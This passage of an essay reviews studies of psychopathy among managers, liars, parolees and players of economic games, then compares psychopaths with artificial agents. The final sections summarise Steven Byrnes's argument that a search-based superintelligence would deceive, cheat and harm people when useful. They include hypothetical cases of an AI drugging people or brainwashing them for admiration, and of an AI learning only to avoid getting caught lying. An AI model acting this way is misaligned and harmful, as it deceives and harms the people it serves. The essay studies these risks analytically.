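A better reason to doubt the 21 per cent figure is that it implies an implausibly large difference between supply chain managers and the general population. Suppose that 1 per cent of the general population score above the same cut-off, and that scores follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups. The average supply chain manager would then score about 1.5 standard deviations above the average person, higher than roughly 94 per cent of the population. It is more likely that the survey's cut-off was too low or that its participants were unusual.

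### Eight managers out of 203

Paul Babiak, a consultant to seven companies in the United States, had far better information about the people he studied. The companies had picked 203 employees for programmes that develop promising managers. The 203 included 51 vice-presidents and 21 chief executives or presidents of companies and divisions, but 45 did not manage anyone. Babiak scored each person on the PCL-R, using his own observations and his conversations with their bosses, colleagues and subordinates.

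Eight people, or 3.9 per cent, scored at least 30. The margin of error puts the rate between about 2 and 8 per cent, and the sample includes only employees singled out by their companies, all of which were willing to let a researcher in. When Babiak and colleagues converted the scores to a shorter version of the checklist, 5.9 per cent reached the level that researchers treat as possible psychopathy, compared with 1.2 per cent of a community sample, but the average score was slightly lower than in the community sample. The Psychologist calls this study perhaps the clearest support for higher rates of psychopathy in business, and notes that another common figure, 3 per cent of managers against 1 per cent of the population, comes from a single study.

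The scores have an odd distribution. Four out of five people scored between 0 and 3, one person scored between 25 and 29, and eight scored 30 or more. If psychopathy is a matter of degree, there should be more people just below the cut-off of 30 than above it. Babiak was the only rater, so once he saw someone as a psychopath, he may have scored that person high on every item. The very high average correlation between items (.59) fits this explanation, but it would also fit a sample where a few people had the full syndrome and most had none of it.

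Babiak left out the items on revoked release and varied crime, which did not apply to these employees, and scaled up the scores on the rest. This made it easier for a law-abiding person to reach 30. But a man who was as callous and manipulative as possible, yet also patient, reliable and self-controlled, with an orderly childhood, could score only about 27. To reach 30, each of the eight needed at least three points for impulsivity, irresponsibility, aimlessness, poor behavioural controls or youthful misconduct, so none was a pure example of the patient, callous type.

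### Good talkers with poor appraisals

The companies had their own ratings of most of these people. Five to ten colleagues anonymously rated each person's skills, and in most cases the person's immediate boss appraised their performance against agreed objectives. The table shows how these ratings correlated with PCL-R scores.

| Rating | PCL-R total | Interpersonal facet | Affective facet | Lifestyle facet |
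|---|---|---|---|---|
| Communication | .33 | .34 | .27 | .20 |
| Creativity and innovation | .27 | .28 | .24 | .21 |
| Strategic thinking | .30 | .31 | .20 | .15 |
| Leadership skills | .04 | .06 | -.06 | -.15 |
| Management style | -.49 | -.48 | -.48 | -.46 |
| Being a team player | -.71 | -.71 | -.66 | -.58 |
| Performance appraisal | -.41 | -.40 | -.40 | -.40 |

People who scored above average in psychopathy had roughly a 60 per cent chance of being rated above average for strategic thinking, but a 63 per cent chance of a below-average performance appraisal. Babiak and colleagues conclude that psychopathy is linked more strongly to style than to substance.

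The rating for strategic thinking is weak evidence that these people planned well. It covered seeing the big picture and setting long-range objectives, so someone could score high by announcing an ambitious plan. The appraisal came closer to measuring whether the person carried out the plan. Babiak and colleagues suggest that people can even mistake a lack of realistic goals for vision if someone describes their ideas in the right business language.

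The result may also be weak evidence about real psychopaths, because most of the sample scored close to zero. Babiak and colleagues compared the nine people who scored at least 25 with everyone else. The nine had higher ratings for communication, a real skill that is useful to a manipulator, but lower ratings on "all of the other" measures. If those measures include strategic thinking, coworkers rated the most psychopathic people as worse strategists than the rest.

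The poor appraisals are not conclusive either. Babiak scored these people for psychopathy after talking to their bosses and colleagues, so the same complaints could have raised someone's psychopathy score and lowered their appraisal. Some bosses may also have marked down competent people for being unpleasant.

The way companies chose people for the programmes could also have exaggerated the link, through the same collider bias that can distort studies of prisoners. Suppose a company has 1,000 employees, of whom 100 are charming manipulators and the rest are not charming. In both groups, 20 per cent are good workers. The company picks 5 per cent of those who are neither charming nor good workers, 30 per cent of those who are only one of the two, and 55 per cent of those who are both. Its programme will then include 35 manipulators, of whom 11 (31 per cent) are good workers, and 90 other people,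 of whom 54 (60 per cent) are. The manipulators would look like worse workers than their peers on the programme, even though they are no worse in the company as a whole.

If the psychopathic managers mainly wanted to get ahead, poor appraisals would matter to them only by harming their careers. PCL-R scores were not related to rank (r = .02) or to whether the company thought someone had high potential. Some of the nine highest scorers were vice-presidents or directors, but Babiak and colleagues list none of them among the 21 chief executives and presidents. Two high scorers had been disciplined and put on probation, and both took legal action against their employers. The two people dismissed for poor performance during the study had low scores. Charm may have protected psychopathic managers from some consequences of poor work, but they did not rise higher than other people. Babiak also had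 access to salary data, which would have been a useful test, but he and his colleagues did not report them.

### Rising and performing

Psychologists distinguish between becoming a leader and leading well. *Differential Behavioral Pathways Linking Personality to Leadership Emergence and Effectiveness in Groups* defines becoming a leader as gaining influence in a group and taking on the leader's role, and leading well as directing the group successfully towards its goals. Someone outgoing and confident may become a leader without leading well.

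The distinction between getting promoted and leading well is especially important for people who do not care about others, because a promotion benefits the person who gets it, while good leadership mostly benefits the employer and the team. A self-interested manager who rises quickly and leads badly may therefore be strategically competent, as long as his bad leadership does not eventually harm him.

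*Shall We Serve the Dark Lords?* (Landay, Harms and Crede, 2019) combined 92 independent samples to examine both outcomes. It also covered transformational leadership, in which leaders inspire their followers and help them develop.

| Link with psychopathic tendencies | Everyone | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Becoming a leader | weak, positive | weak, positive | little or none |
| Being an effective leader | weak, negative | weak, positive | negative |
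| Transformational leadership | moderate, negative | negative | negative |

A correlation of .10 is small by convention. It would give someone with above-average psychopathic tendencies about a 53 per cent chance of being above average at becoming a leader, so even a reliable advantage would be hard to notice in any one company. Credé told Iowa State University that there was "simply no evidence" that psychopaths staff every executive suite.

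*Motivation to Lead as Mediator of Relations Between the Dark Triad* reports that Landay and colleagues found a positive link between psychopathic tendencies and measures such as the number of leadership positions a person had held, but not peers' ratings of informal leadership. People with these tendencies may therefore be better at winning appointments than at persuading colleagues to follow them. But someone who changes jobs often can also accumulate many positions without rising far. Croom and colleagues found more psychopathic traits among more senior executives, which conflicts with Babiak's result.

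Harms attributes the difference between men and women to a double standard, in which people tolerate ruthless behaviour from men but penalise it in women. This is reasonable, but the studies mostly measured effectiveness through ratings by bosses, colleagues, subordinates or the leaders themselves. Such ratings cannot show whether women with these traits lead worse than similar men or whether people judge them more harshly.

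Landay and colleagues also found small but consistent curved relationships between psychopathic tendencies and all three outcomes. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, Landay and Harms suggest that leaders may be most effective when their psychopathic tendencies are somewhere between very low and very high. They think people with very low scores may lack the boldness to make hard decisions in uncertain times, while those with very high scores are reckless and nasty. If they are right, moderately high scorers may do well because they are bold, and their slight callousness need not help them.

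### Performance and misconduct

A larger body of research covers employees in general. *A Meta-Analysis of the Dark Triad and Work Behavior* (O'Boyle, Forsyth and colleagues, 2012) combined 245 samples with 43,907 participants, three quarters of whom lived in the United States. More psychopathic employees did their jobs somewhat worse and were more likely to steal, mistreat colleagues or otherwise harm their employers. Together, psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism explained a moderate share of the differences in misconduct, but not in job performance. Misconduct can benefit the employee, as when he steals without being caught.

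These results concern fairly mild traits. O'Boyle and colleagues excluded prisoners and clinical patients and used only self-reports of personality. On the most common psychopathy measure, workers' scores had only 77 per cent of the spread in the test's norming sample, which included many patients. A correlation of -.10 with performance among such workers would correspond to about -.13 in a group with the full spread. Studying people with mild traits therefore probably understates the harm to performance, but the correlation is still weak after this adjustment.

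O'Boyle and colleagues also point out that reaching a position of authority may be a sign that someone can hide or suppress behaviour that damages relationships at work. Studies of executives would then cover the most self-controlled callous people and leave out those whose careers failed early.

Poor relationships may explain much of the weak performance. *Examining the mechanisms linking Dark Triad traits to OCB through LMX* (2026) cites research suggesting that psychopathic people may do well in jobs that involve tasks more than people. Babiak's strongest result, the correlation of -.71 with being a team player, is consistent with this explanation. A manager has to work through others, so he can fail if they distrust him, even when his plans are sound.

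### Which traits help at work?

*Dangerously Intelligent* summarises studies of income, promotion and other kinds of success that separate callous, unemotional traits from impulsive ones. Many found that impulsive traits were linked to less success. Some found no link between callous traits and success, while others found a positive one. The comparison with a capable, uncaring agent requires roughly this pattern, though a positive link could also arise if some measures of callous traits include boldness.

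Smith (2013), in *Implications of Psychopathy for the Workplace*, notes that most researchers have concentrated on the harm psychopathy does at work, although scattered studies link it with some useful leadership behaviour. Boldness may explain much of this advantage. *Can Psychopathy Be Adaptive at Work?* measured boldness separately from meanness and disinhibition, and followed about 280 people over time. Those who rated themselves as bold at work later reported greater well-being (a standardised coefficient of .56) and better performance (.32). The performance result is weaker evidence because bold people may overrate their own work. However, subordinates described bold managers as less abusive, and mean or disinhibited ones as more abusive.

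Meanness may do more damage when a leader has more power. PsyPost's *Teams led by powerful but psychopathic leaders perform worse, study finds* (2023) describes research by Iris Kranefeld, which found that teams performed worse under leaders who were very mean and had a lot of power. The leader suffers for the team's poor performance only if someone holds him responsible.

Psychopathic traits seem to have modest effects on ordinary careers. *Correlates of psychopathic personality traits in everyday life* reports an internet survey that asked 3,388 people about leadership, occupation and other parts of life. Most of the links with psychopathic traits were small, and none was more than medium.

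It is also unclear whether high scorers in business lack concern for others. *Understanding the Manifestation of Psychopathic Personality Characteristics Across Populations* (Brooks, 2017) compared 60 professionals and business students with 115 people from the community and 44 offenders on probation or parole. The business group was bolder than the community group, and the offenders were more impulsive. Higher psychopathy scores predicted less empathy in the offender and community groups, but not in the business group. With only 60 people in the business group, the study had about a two in three chance of detecting a correlation of .30, so it could have missed a moderate link. But if the result is right, business people with high questionnaire scores may be mostly bold, which would make them poor examples of people who do not care about others.

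### Success by whose standards?

WU Vienna's *Psychopaths in the C-Suite* describes a study in which Günter Stahl and his colleagues used the PCL-R to score six chief executives behind famous frauds, including Jeffrey Skilling of Enron and Bernard Ebbers of WorldCom. All six scored above the population average but below the cut-off for psychopathy. All had Machiavellian tendencies and two were strongly narcissistic, but the researchers found no sign of such behaviour in their childhood or adolescence. They also found weak oversight and badly designed incentives at the six companies, which may have encouraged the misconduct.

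The checklist partly explains why these men fell short. A person with no youthful misconduct and no revoked release can score at most 34, so he needs nearly full marks on everything else to reach 30. The study therefore does not show that the six cared about the people they harmed. They are also not good examples of lasting success. They had reached the top in rank and pay, but courts convicted five of them, and some received very long prison sentences, which they presumably wanted to avoid. Other executives may have behaved the same way without being caught, and a study of famous scandals cannot include them.

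Rank and pay can also understate a person's success if he never wanted much of either. *The Dark Triad traits in the South African workplace* (2025) reports that more psychopathic people were less interested in artistic and social careers, and in "enterprising" ones, which involve persuading and leading others. They were more interested in "realistic" careers, which usually involve practical work with tools, machines or materials. If this holds elsewhere, many psychopathic people are not trying to become executives, so their absence from those jobs is not evidence that they plan badly. The paper's own interpretation is that impulsiveness makes it hard for them to pursue any career interest for long. Researchers could separate these explanations by asking callous people early in their careers what they want, and checking years later whether they got it.

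## Lying, manipulation and bargaining

Babiak's psychopathic managers seem to have overcome some poor appraisals through charm, and deceit is the skill people most readily attribute to psychopaths. But people may call someone a great liar because he lies often, lies without reluctance, lies without being noticed, or profits from his lies. A man who gives his boss a new, transparent excuse every Monday lies often and willingly, but he gains little and damages his reputation. An embezzler who tells one undetected lie a year and lives on the proceeds is much closer to a capable agent that does not care about others.

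Psychopathic people lie a lot partly by definition, because "pathological lying" and "conning and manipulation" are both PCL-R items, together worth up to 4 of the 40 points. These items don't measure whether a person lies well or gains from it. A rater can give full marks on both to a man whose lies all failed, and failed lies are the most likely to end up in a case file.

Research has found little evidence that psychopathic people are unusually skilled liars. *Psychopathic Traits and Their Relationship with the Cognitive Costs and Compulsive Nature of Lying* (Verschuere and in 't Hout, 2016) cites an early review by Hare and colleagues, who found "a marked discrepancy" between the research results and clinicians' descriptions of psychopathic deceit. Researchers have since used polygraph tests, cheating experiments and case files, but the support for unusual skill is still inconsistent.

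### The effort of lying

Lying normally takes more effort than telling the truth, because the truth comes to mind first and the liar has to replace it. If psychopaths are natural liars, lying should take them less effort. Verschuere and in 't Hout tested this on 50 violent male offenders in three Dutch forensic institutions. The men answered simple questions, such as whether it was 2014, by pressing "yes" or "no" as fast as they could. A cue before each question told them to lie, to tell the truth or to choose for themselves. The men started with €5 and lost 5 cents for each error and 20 cents for each slow answer.

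The men made errors on 32 per cent of the lies they were told to tell and on 18 per cent of the truths, and took about a tenth of a second longer to lie. Their total scores on a psychopathy questionnaire had little or no link with the extra time (r = -.11) or the extra errors (r = -.07). Callous men seemed to find lying easier, as they made fewer extra errors (r = -.29), but this correlation fell to -.22 and was no longer statistically significant when two men with extreme scores were excluded. With only 50 men, the margin of error for the correlation with extra time runs from about -.38 to .17, so the study could have missed a moderate advantage.

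When the men could choose whether to lie, the most grandiose and manipulative third lied 31 per cent of the time and the least manipulative third 10 per cent. Verschuere and in 't Hout suggest that this lying was compulsive, because it led to more errors and slower answers, which cost the men money. But a lie raised the chance of an error by 14 percentage points, and each error cost 5 cents, so the eight or nine extra lies that a manipulative man told cost him only about 6 cents, plus a little for slow answers. He may have accepted that loss to make a dull task more interesting. Verschuere and in 't Hout also mention that the men may have pressed buttons at random, since many of the manipulative ones lied about half the time.

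The men who chose to lie more often also found lying easier, whatever their psychopathy scores. Practice may explain this. *Learning to Lie* describes an earlier experiment in which lying became easier for people while they were doing it often. A psychopathic man may therefore lie smoothly because he has lied often for years, which would make lying easier for anyone.

The Dutch experiment also differs greatly from real deception, because nobody was listening. A delay of a tenth of a second would hardly reveal a lie in conversation. A good liar needs a plausible story, a memory of what he has already said and some idea of what the listener knows. Manipulative prisoners' verbal fluency might help them with this, but participants in the experiment only had to answer "yes" or "no".

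It may not take much skill to deceive a stranger. In *Defectors Cannot Be Detected during "Small Talk" with Strangers*, observers tried to guess from people's small talk who would betray a partner in a game. Their guesses were inaccurate, and they disagreed with one another. If almost anyone can hide an intention to betray a stranger, callous people may stand out for their willingness to deceive rather than their skill at it.

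### Faking on questionnaires

People can also deceive psychologists by pretending to be better or sicker than they are. Many questionnaires include scales to detect this. Scales for "faking good" list virtues that few people have, and scales for "faking bad" list bizarre symptoms that real patients rarely report. *The Relation Between Self-Reported Psychopathic Traits and Distorted Response Styles* (Ray, Hall and colleagues, 2013) pooled 45 studies that gave such scales along with the PPI or the LSRP.

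| Psychopathy score | Faking good | Faking bad |
|---|---|---|
| Total | -.11 | .27 |
| Fearless dominance (PPI) or selfish, manipulative attitudes (LSRP) | .00 | .07 |
| Impulsive traits (either questionnaire) | -.16 | .32 |

People with high psychopathy scores claimed slightly fewer virtues than others, and Ray and colleagues conclude that researchers need not worry much about psychopathic people making themselves look good. This is reassuring about people with high scores, but a psychopathic man who fakes well will deny his callousness and get a low score. The studies would then count him as a person without psychopathic traits who claims many virtues, which would help to produce the negative correlation between psychopathy scores and claimed virtues.

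The link with faking bad is also weak evidence of deceit. It comes almost entirely from impulsive traits, and people may tick bizarre symptoms because they are careless, confused or actually distressed.

Ray and colleagues describe research in which people with high psychopathy scores were more willing than others to fake mental illness and more confident that they could get away with it, but not significantly better at it. In another study, patients who had been acquitted as insane and were known to have malingered, or pretended to be ill, scored higher on both PCL-R factors than patients who had not malingered. Because the hospital had caught these men, this study is also evidence of willingness to malinger rather than skill at it.

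Verschuere and in 't Hout suggest that manipulative offenders may overrate their skill at lying, and so lie when they would do better to tell the truth. This would help to explain how someone could have a long history of deceit and have gained little from it.

### Winning over the parole board

The best evidence that psychopathic people benefit from deceit comes from Canadian prisons. In *Crime Profiles and Conditional Release Performance of Psychopathic and Non-Psychopathic Sexual Offenders*, Porter, Ten Brinke and Wilson (2009) examined the files of 310 men, both sexual and non-sexual offenders. Psychopathic men were about 2.5 times as likely as the others to win conditional release, which lets a prisoner serve part of his sentence outside prison, although they had committed more crimes. According to the Maclean's article *Get out of jail early in Canada*, the 90 psychopathic men were back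 in prison after about a year, compared with about two years for the others.

Porter and colleagues had expected psychopathic men to do well by performing convincingly at their hearings, and they attribute the result to a talent for persuading parole boards. Unlike the laboratory studies, this one involved high stakes and a sceptical audience that could check each man's record. If skill explains the result, psychopathic men are much better liars than the experiments suggest.

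Persistence could have a similar effect. Suppose every application for release has a 20 per cent chance of success, whoever makes it. A man who applies four times then has a 59 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. Someone who keeps returning to prison also has more occasions to apply. Comparing success rates per application would remove this effect.

The checklist also includes the item "revocation of conditional release", on which a man can score only if he has been released. If raters scored these men after their releases, being released and then failing would have raised their psychopathy scores. The item is worth only 2 points, so it cannot explain the whole difference, but it could have pushed some men over a cut-off.

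Boards may also be easy to fool. A board that gives weight to remorse will favour anyone willing to express remorse he does not feel. Doing so takes some fluency but no special skill, especially if people are as bad at spotting a future betrayal as the observers of small talk were. To separate skill from willingness, researchers could check whether charming psychopathic men do better than equally callous men without charm, and whether the advantage disappears when boards decide from written files alone.

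Given the laboratory evidence, these men more likely persuaded the boards because they were willing to lie and the boards were easy to fool than because they were exceptionally skilled, though skill may have contributed. Whatever persuaded the boards did not help the men stay free.

### Taking the neighbour's water

Economic games measure exploitation more directly, because they assign it a payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will do. *Diminished cooperativeness of psychopaths in a prisoner's dilemma game yields higher rewards* (Mokros, Menner and colleagues, 2008) used a version about a water shortage. Each day a player could collect his own ration (cooperate) or take his neighbour's as well (defect).

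| | Neighbour cooperates | Neighbour defects |
|---|---|---|
| Player cooperates | 5 litres each | player 0, neighbour 8 |
| Player defects | player 8, neighbour 0 | 1 litre each |

The player gets more by defecting whatever the neighbour does, so a selfish player should defect if the game lasts one round. But if both defect, each gets 1 litre instead of 5, so in a longer game he has to consider how the neighbour will respond.

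This game lasted 40 rounds, and the neighbour was a computer program. It cooperated until the player had defected twice in a row, then defected until he cooperated again. A player who always cooperated got 200 litres. One who always defected got 8 litres in each of the first two rounds and 1 in each of the other 38, or 54 in all. The best strategy, defecting every other round and in both of the last two, earned 263 litres.

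Mokros and colleagues used a game to compare 24 psychopathic men from high-security psychiatric hospitals with 24 men from the general population. Noll, Endrass and colleagues later gave the same game to 28 bank traders (*A Comparison of Professional Traders and Psychopaths*, 2012).

| Average result | Psychopathic patients | General population | Bank traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defected at least once | 42% | 8% | 79% |
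| Defections in 40 rounds | 4.4 | 0.2 | 12.3 |
| Player's water (litres) | 204.9 | 200.2 | 201.9 |
| Neighbour's water (litres) | 181.2 | 199.2 | 148.2 |

The psychopathic men's "higher rewards" were about 2 per cent more water. Fourteen of them never defected and got exactly 200 litres each, so the ten who did defect averaged about 212. Those ten gained less than a fifth of the extra 63 litres available. They were willing to exploit a forgiving neighbour but not good at it, though the water was imaginary and some may not have tried hard.

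The traders defected far more than the patients, although their average psychopathy score was lower and close to that of the general population. Noll and colleagues think that the traders wanted to beat the neighbour more than they wanted water. However, the researchers had told the traders about the earlier results, which may have turned the game into a contest with psychopaths. In any case, frequent defection is weak evidence of psychopathy.

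Other studies mostly find that high scorers cooperate less. In *Neural Correlates of Social Cooperation and Non-Cooperation as a Function of Psychopathy* (Rilling, Glenn and colleagues, 2007), 30 people played repeatedly with human partners, and those with higher scores defected more, especially the men. But Noll and colleagues cite a 1976 study in which Widom found that psychopaths were as cooperative as other people.

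*Psychopathy and Economic Behavior Among Prison Inmates* (Balafoutas, García-Gallego and colleagues, 2021) had inmates in two Greek prisons play games for real money. In a single-round prisoner's dilemma, inmates who defected averaged 62 on the LSRP psychopathy scale, and those who cooperated averaged 55. In a second game, one inmate could trust another with money, which doubled the total to €40. The other could then split it equally or keep €35. Those who kept €35 averaged 65 on the LSRP, and those who shared equally averaged 55. Both games were anonymous and nobody could retaliate, so the selfish choice paid best, and the more psychopathic inmates tended to make it.

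### Turning down money

The six primary psychopaths in Koenigs and colleagues' study often rejected low offers in the ultimatum game, even though rejecting an offer earned them nothing. Each man considered 19 offers to divide $10, supposedly from 19 different inmates in another state. The psychopaths accepted 63 per cent of $3 offers, 17 per cent of $2 offers and 10 per cent of $1 offers, while the prisoners as a whole accepted 83, 56 and 52 per cent. If every offer had counted, the psychopaths would have collected about $12 of the $30 in these low offers, and the average prisoner about $21.

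Their own offers were shrewder, averaging 52 per cent of the money when the other player could refuse and 25 per cent when he could not. They apparently foresaw that a stranger would reject a low offer, but could not stop themselves from rejecting one. Patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex accept low offers about as rarely, and Koenigs and colleagues link such refusals to poor control of anger.

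Refusing a bad offer can be sensible if others will hear about it, and a prisoner may have learned not to let anyone cheat him. But the researchers told these men that their answers would not affect later offers. The evidence for the finding is also weak. *Unfair offers, unfair offenders?* compared only 18 psychopathic offenders with 14 other offenders and 18 men from outside prison. According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Decision-Making in Offender Populations*, the psychopathic offenders responded much like the men from outside, and the other offenders differed.

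### Strangers and regular partners

Defection yields the most among strangers. With the water game's payoffs, a man who cheats 40 trusting strangers once each gets 320 litres, compared with 54 for cheating the same neighbour 40 times. If each partnership lasts *n* rounds and partners forgive one defection, constant defection yields 14 + *n* litres per partner (for two rounds or more) and constant cooperation yields 5*n*. Constant defection therefore yields more only in partnerships of three rounds or fewer.

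Some callous people seem to consider whether they will meet someone again when deciding whether to cooperate. For *The strategy of psychopathy* (2013), Gervais and colleagues had students talk in small groups for ten minutes and then play an unannounced, single round of the prisoner's dilemma. Students who scored higher for callousness and manipulation were more likely to defect against people who had often interrupted them, and against people when the conversation had given no sign that they would meet again. Defecting when no future meeting was likely looks like calculation, since there is little to gain from the goodwill of someone you will never see again. Defecting against people who interrupted could just as easily be resentment.

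PsyPost's *Subclinical psychopathy is associated with strategic social behavior* (2021) also reports that other players were no more likely to defect against these students, or to expect them to defect. The students therefore suffered no visible penalty, but the game had only one round, so their victims had no chance to retaliate.

In *Propensity to Punish in High Psychopathy may Promote Cooperation*, Balbuena, Kolla and Logan (2026) had 60 male students play 40 rounds of a game with the same partner, choosing each time whether to cooperate or defect. Half had high scores on the LSRP psychopathy scale and half had low ones. Each point was worth a cent. High scorers won 73.5 points on average and low scorers 74.0. Constant cooperation would have earned 100. High scorers defected about as often as low scorers after a partner cooperated (42 and 45 per cent of the time), but more often after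 a partner defected (78 and 68 per cent).

The researchers then simulated a population of players who behaved like these students, along with a few who played "tit-for-tat", cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. Tit-for-tat players earned 100 points with one another and displaced the players modelled on both kinds of student. When the researchers replaced the tit-for-tat players with less consistent ones, who sometimes cheated unprovoked and sometimes let cheating pass, the players modelled on students with high psychopathy scores took over. Whether a psychopathic style succeeds therefore depends on how reliably other people reward cooperation and punish betrayal.

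A man who cheats everyone can keep finding strangers by moving on, but he gives up the benefits of staying, such as promotion, credit and friends who would help him. A more patient exploiter could stay. In the water game, he could defect every other round against the same forgiving neighbour and average 6.5 litres a round indefinitely. Outside the laboratory, he could also lie to keep his partner from learning who had taken the water. Players in these repeated games could see from the results what their partners had done, so the games do not test whether psychopathic people can hide a betrayal from someone who knows them well.

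## What carries over from psychopaths to artificial agents

Psychopathic people are often willing to exploit others but not especially good at it, while an artificial agent might be just as willing and far more able. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher at the research organisation Astera, considers artificial superintelligence (ASI), meaning AI far more capable than people. He expects it to lie, cheat and steal whenever that serves its ends, and not to care whether anyone lives or dies, unless someone invents a way to prevent this.

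### An argument from algorithms

Byrnes writes his argument as a dialogue with an imaginary optimist, who points out that hardly any of the minds we know, whether people or language models, are ruthless. Byrnes agrees that ruthlessness is a very specific thing to expect and that he needs a positive reason to expect it. His reasoning runs roughly like this:

1. Some future AI will do very impressive things, such as running innovative companies for years or inventing new kinds of science. An AI that acted at random would practically never manage this, so something must explain how it finds the right actions.
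2. Only two explanations work in practice. Either the AI searches for actions that bring about the outcomes it wants, or it imitates what skilled people would do.
3. Imitation cannot take an AI far beyond what people have already worked out, so a superintelligence will have to rely on search.
4. A search of this kind looks for whatever best achieves the objective, "by any means available". It will settle on deception or harm if they work best, unless something in the objective counts against them.
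5. In people, social instincts count against them. Nobody yet knows how to build something similar into an AI.

Byrnes's examples illustrate the fourth step. An AI with the objective of making someone happy might forcibly drug that person, and an AI that loses points for lying may learn only that getting caught is bad. Byrnes says that people who built such systems in the 2010s know this behaviour well. He is mainly describing "brain-like" AI, which would predict the results of its possible actions, judge how good those results are, and learn from a numerical reward (reinforcement learning).

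He uses "sociopath" only as a label for the behaviour he predicts, so his argument doesn't depend on whether human psychopaths exist or how well they plan. Nerantzi, by contrast, started from traits that she thought psychopaths and AI agents share.

Research on psychopaths still bears indirectly on the argument, because it supports the weak claim that intelligence does not guarantee kindness and may help show where kindness comes from. Byrnes says something in the brain makes most people nice to their friends and family, and he would like to put something similar into AI. He gives this as his reason for being interested in cluster B personality disorders, which include antisocial and narcissistic personality disorder. If callous people turned out to have normal social instincts, that would be strong evidence against his account of kindness. The evidence that psychopathic people care less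 about others is consistent with his account but too general to confirm it.

### Why sympathy is not enough

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes divides the instincts that make people nice into two main drives. Sympathy makes it rewarding to think that a friend is happy and unpleasant to think that he is suffering. Approval makes it rewarding to think that a friend has a good opinion of you.

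An AI with sympathy alone could still be ruthless. It would care how people feel but not what they want, so it might strap everyone to tables and keep them on heroin drips to maximize their pleasure. Byrnes thinks the desire for approval restrains people from acting this way, because it develops into pride, respect for other people's preferences and a wish to live up to social norms. But this desire can go wrong too, since an AI that wanted admiration might brainwash people into giving it.

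He hopes the right mixture would work. Very strong sympathy would overwhelm every other motive and very weak sympathy would do nothing, so some strength in between should be useful, although he does not know which. The AI would also have to sympathize with the right things. If it left people out, it would treat them as most of us treat bacteria, and if it included teddy bears, it would waste resources on their welfare.

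If Byrnes is right, an uncaring mind can lack some social drives and have others. A psychopath who craves admiration may have little sympathy but a strong wish for approval. Byrnes also describes two hostile drives, which make it rewarding to see enemies suffer and to provoke them. The prisoners who gave up money to punish an unfair offer seem to have had something like these hostile drives. Byrnes would leave both out of an AI. An AI with none of the four drives would have no desire for revenge or cruelty, and would hurt people only when it was useful or when they were in the way. An uncaring AI could therefore be less spiteful than psychopaths are.

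### Psychopathy as a warning to designers

Psychopathy can also help designers identify faults to avoid in artificial agents. Two candidates come from laboratory studies. Drayton found that psychopathic men take another person's viewpoint accurately when asked but do so less automatically, and Blair found that they learn poorly from losses.

The first finding suggests that an AI should not be able to choose when to consider other people. Before every action, it would have to predict how each option would affect them and weigh those predictions in its decision. The second suggests that an AI should learn as well from penalties as from rewards. Designers might neglect penalties because it is easier to specify what an AI should do than everything it should not do, or because punishing a machine seems cruel.

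Whether the proposal about perspective-taking works depends on how the AI uses its predictions. A swindler who could not help noticing his victims' fears would swindle them more effectively. The AI must also count harm to others as a reason not to act, and Byrnes says nobody has worked out how to give it that motive.

The proposal about penalties is weaker. In most reinforcement learning, rewards and penalties are points on a single scale. Suppose an agent takes exactly 100 actions and each scores between -5 and 5. Adding 5 points to every score removes the penalties but raises the total for every plan by 500, so the best plan stays the same. The difference between winning and losing that mattered in Blair's task therefore need not exist for such an agent.

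Learning well from punishment would not make an agent care about anyone. A psychopath who learned perfectly from his arrests might only learn to avoid arrest. Poor learning from punishment is one thing that makes psychopaths less capable, so a callous AI without this fault could be more dangerous.

### Loosemore and the "Gobbling Psychopath"

In 2008 the AI researcher Stephen Omohundro wrote that AI systems without explicit goals to the contrary were "likely to behave like human sociopaths in their pursuit of resources". In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip* (2014), Loosemore called this imagined machine the "Gobbling Psychopath" and argued that the idea is incoherent.

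Loosemore thinks such predictions assume an AI that stores its knowledge and goals as explicit statements, calculates which action has the highest value and never doubts the answer. If programmers tell this AI to make people happy and it decides to put everyone on a dopamine drip, they will object that they didn't mean that. The AI can carry on only if it refuses to consider that its reasoning has gone wrong. Loosemore argues that a superintelligence would know its reasoning is fallible, so he expects it to notice the contradiction and redesign itself. He prefers systems in which many weak constraints jointly determine what to do, so that no single badly worded goal can control the system's behavior. He points to about seven billion people as working examples of such systems, and says no logical system has reached human-level intelligence.

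Loosemore's argument works only against a machine that aims to do what its programmers meant but misunderstands them. An AI with a different goal could understand that its programmers did not intend the drip and still prefer it, because its objective rewards happiness rather than obedience. People can also understand without caring, like the adolescent offenders who recognised moral rules but thought it more permissible to break them.

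Loosemore's seven billion examples include psychopaths. If 1 per cent of adults are psychopathic, there are tens of millions of them, so having a flexible mind that takes account of context does not guarantee kindness. Byrnes's argument also does not depend on the design that Loosemore attacks, because a neural network can learn to pursue a reward without storing its goals as explicit statements.

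### Imitating people who care

Language models are a more serious difficulty for the comparison with psychopaths. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a vast amount of human writing. Most of the people who wrote it cared about others to some extent, so a model that imitates them will tend to behave as if it does too. Byrnes accepts this. He thinks today's models get their abilities almost entirely from imitation, with little from the reinforcement learning developers add afterwards, and are not ruthless by default.

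He does not think this makes superintelligence safe, because he sees only two possibilities. Language models may keep relying on imitation, in which case they will never become superintelligent and some other kind of AI will. Or developers may find a way to take them far beyond human knowledge, which he thinks would require the full power of search and so bring back the ruthlessness.

Some of Byrnes's readers doubt that search and imitation are the only options. One points out that people learn from many things that surprise them, which is neither imitation nor an especially dangerous pursuit of outcomes. Another argues that a perfect imitator of people would also imitate how they invent things. Byrnes replies that a model can imitate someone who has not studied a branch of mathematics and someone who has studied it for a month, but not the learning that turns the first into the second, at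 least not well enough to invent a new field.

The deeper disagreement is whether kindness learned from people would last. Byrnes imagines sealing millions of language models in a box for the equivalent of thousands of years and checking whether they have developed new sciences, each building on earlier ones, as humanity did. To do so, they would need some standard for deciding which new ideas to keep, or their errors would accumulate. He thinks this standard would amount to an objective, and that learning from it would gradually dilute whatever the models had picked up from people.

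Suppose a model starts with 100 units of human writing and each round of learning adds 100 units of its own material. After 99 rounds, human writing makes up 1 per cent of the total. One reader suggests that developers could keep training the model's character throughout. If a tenth of each round were character training, that training and the human writing would together make up about 11 per cent of the total after 99 rounds, and their share would never fall below 10 per cent. This answers the point about dilution, but a small amount of training towards a powerful objective might still have more influence than a large amount of training in good manners.

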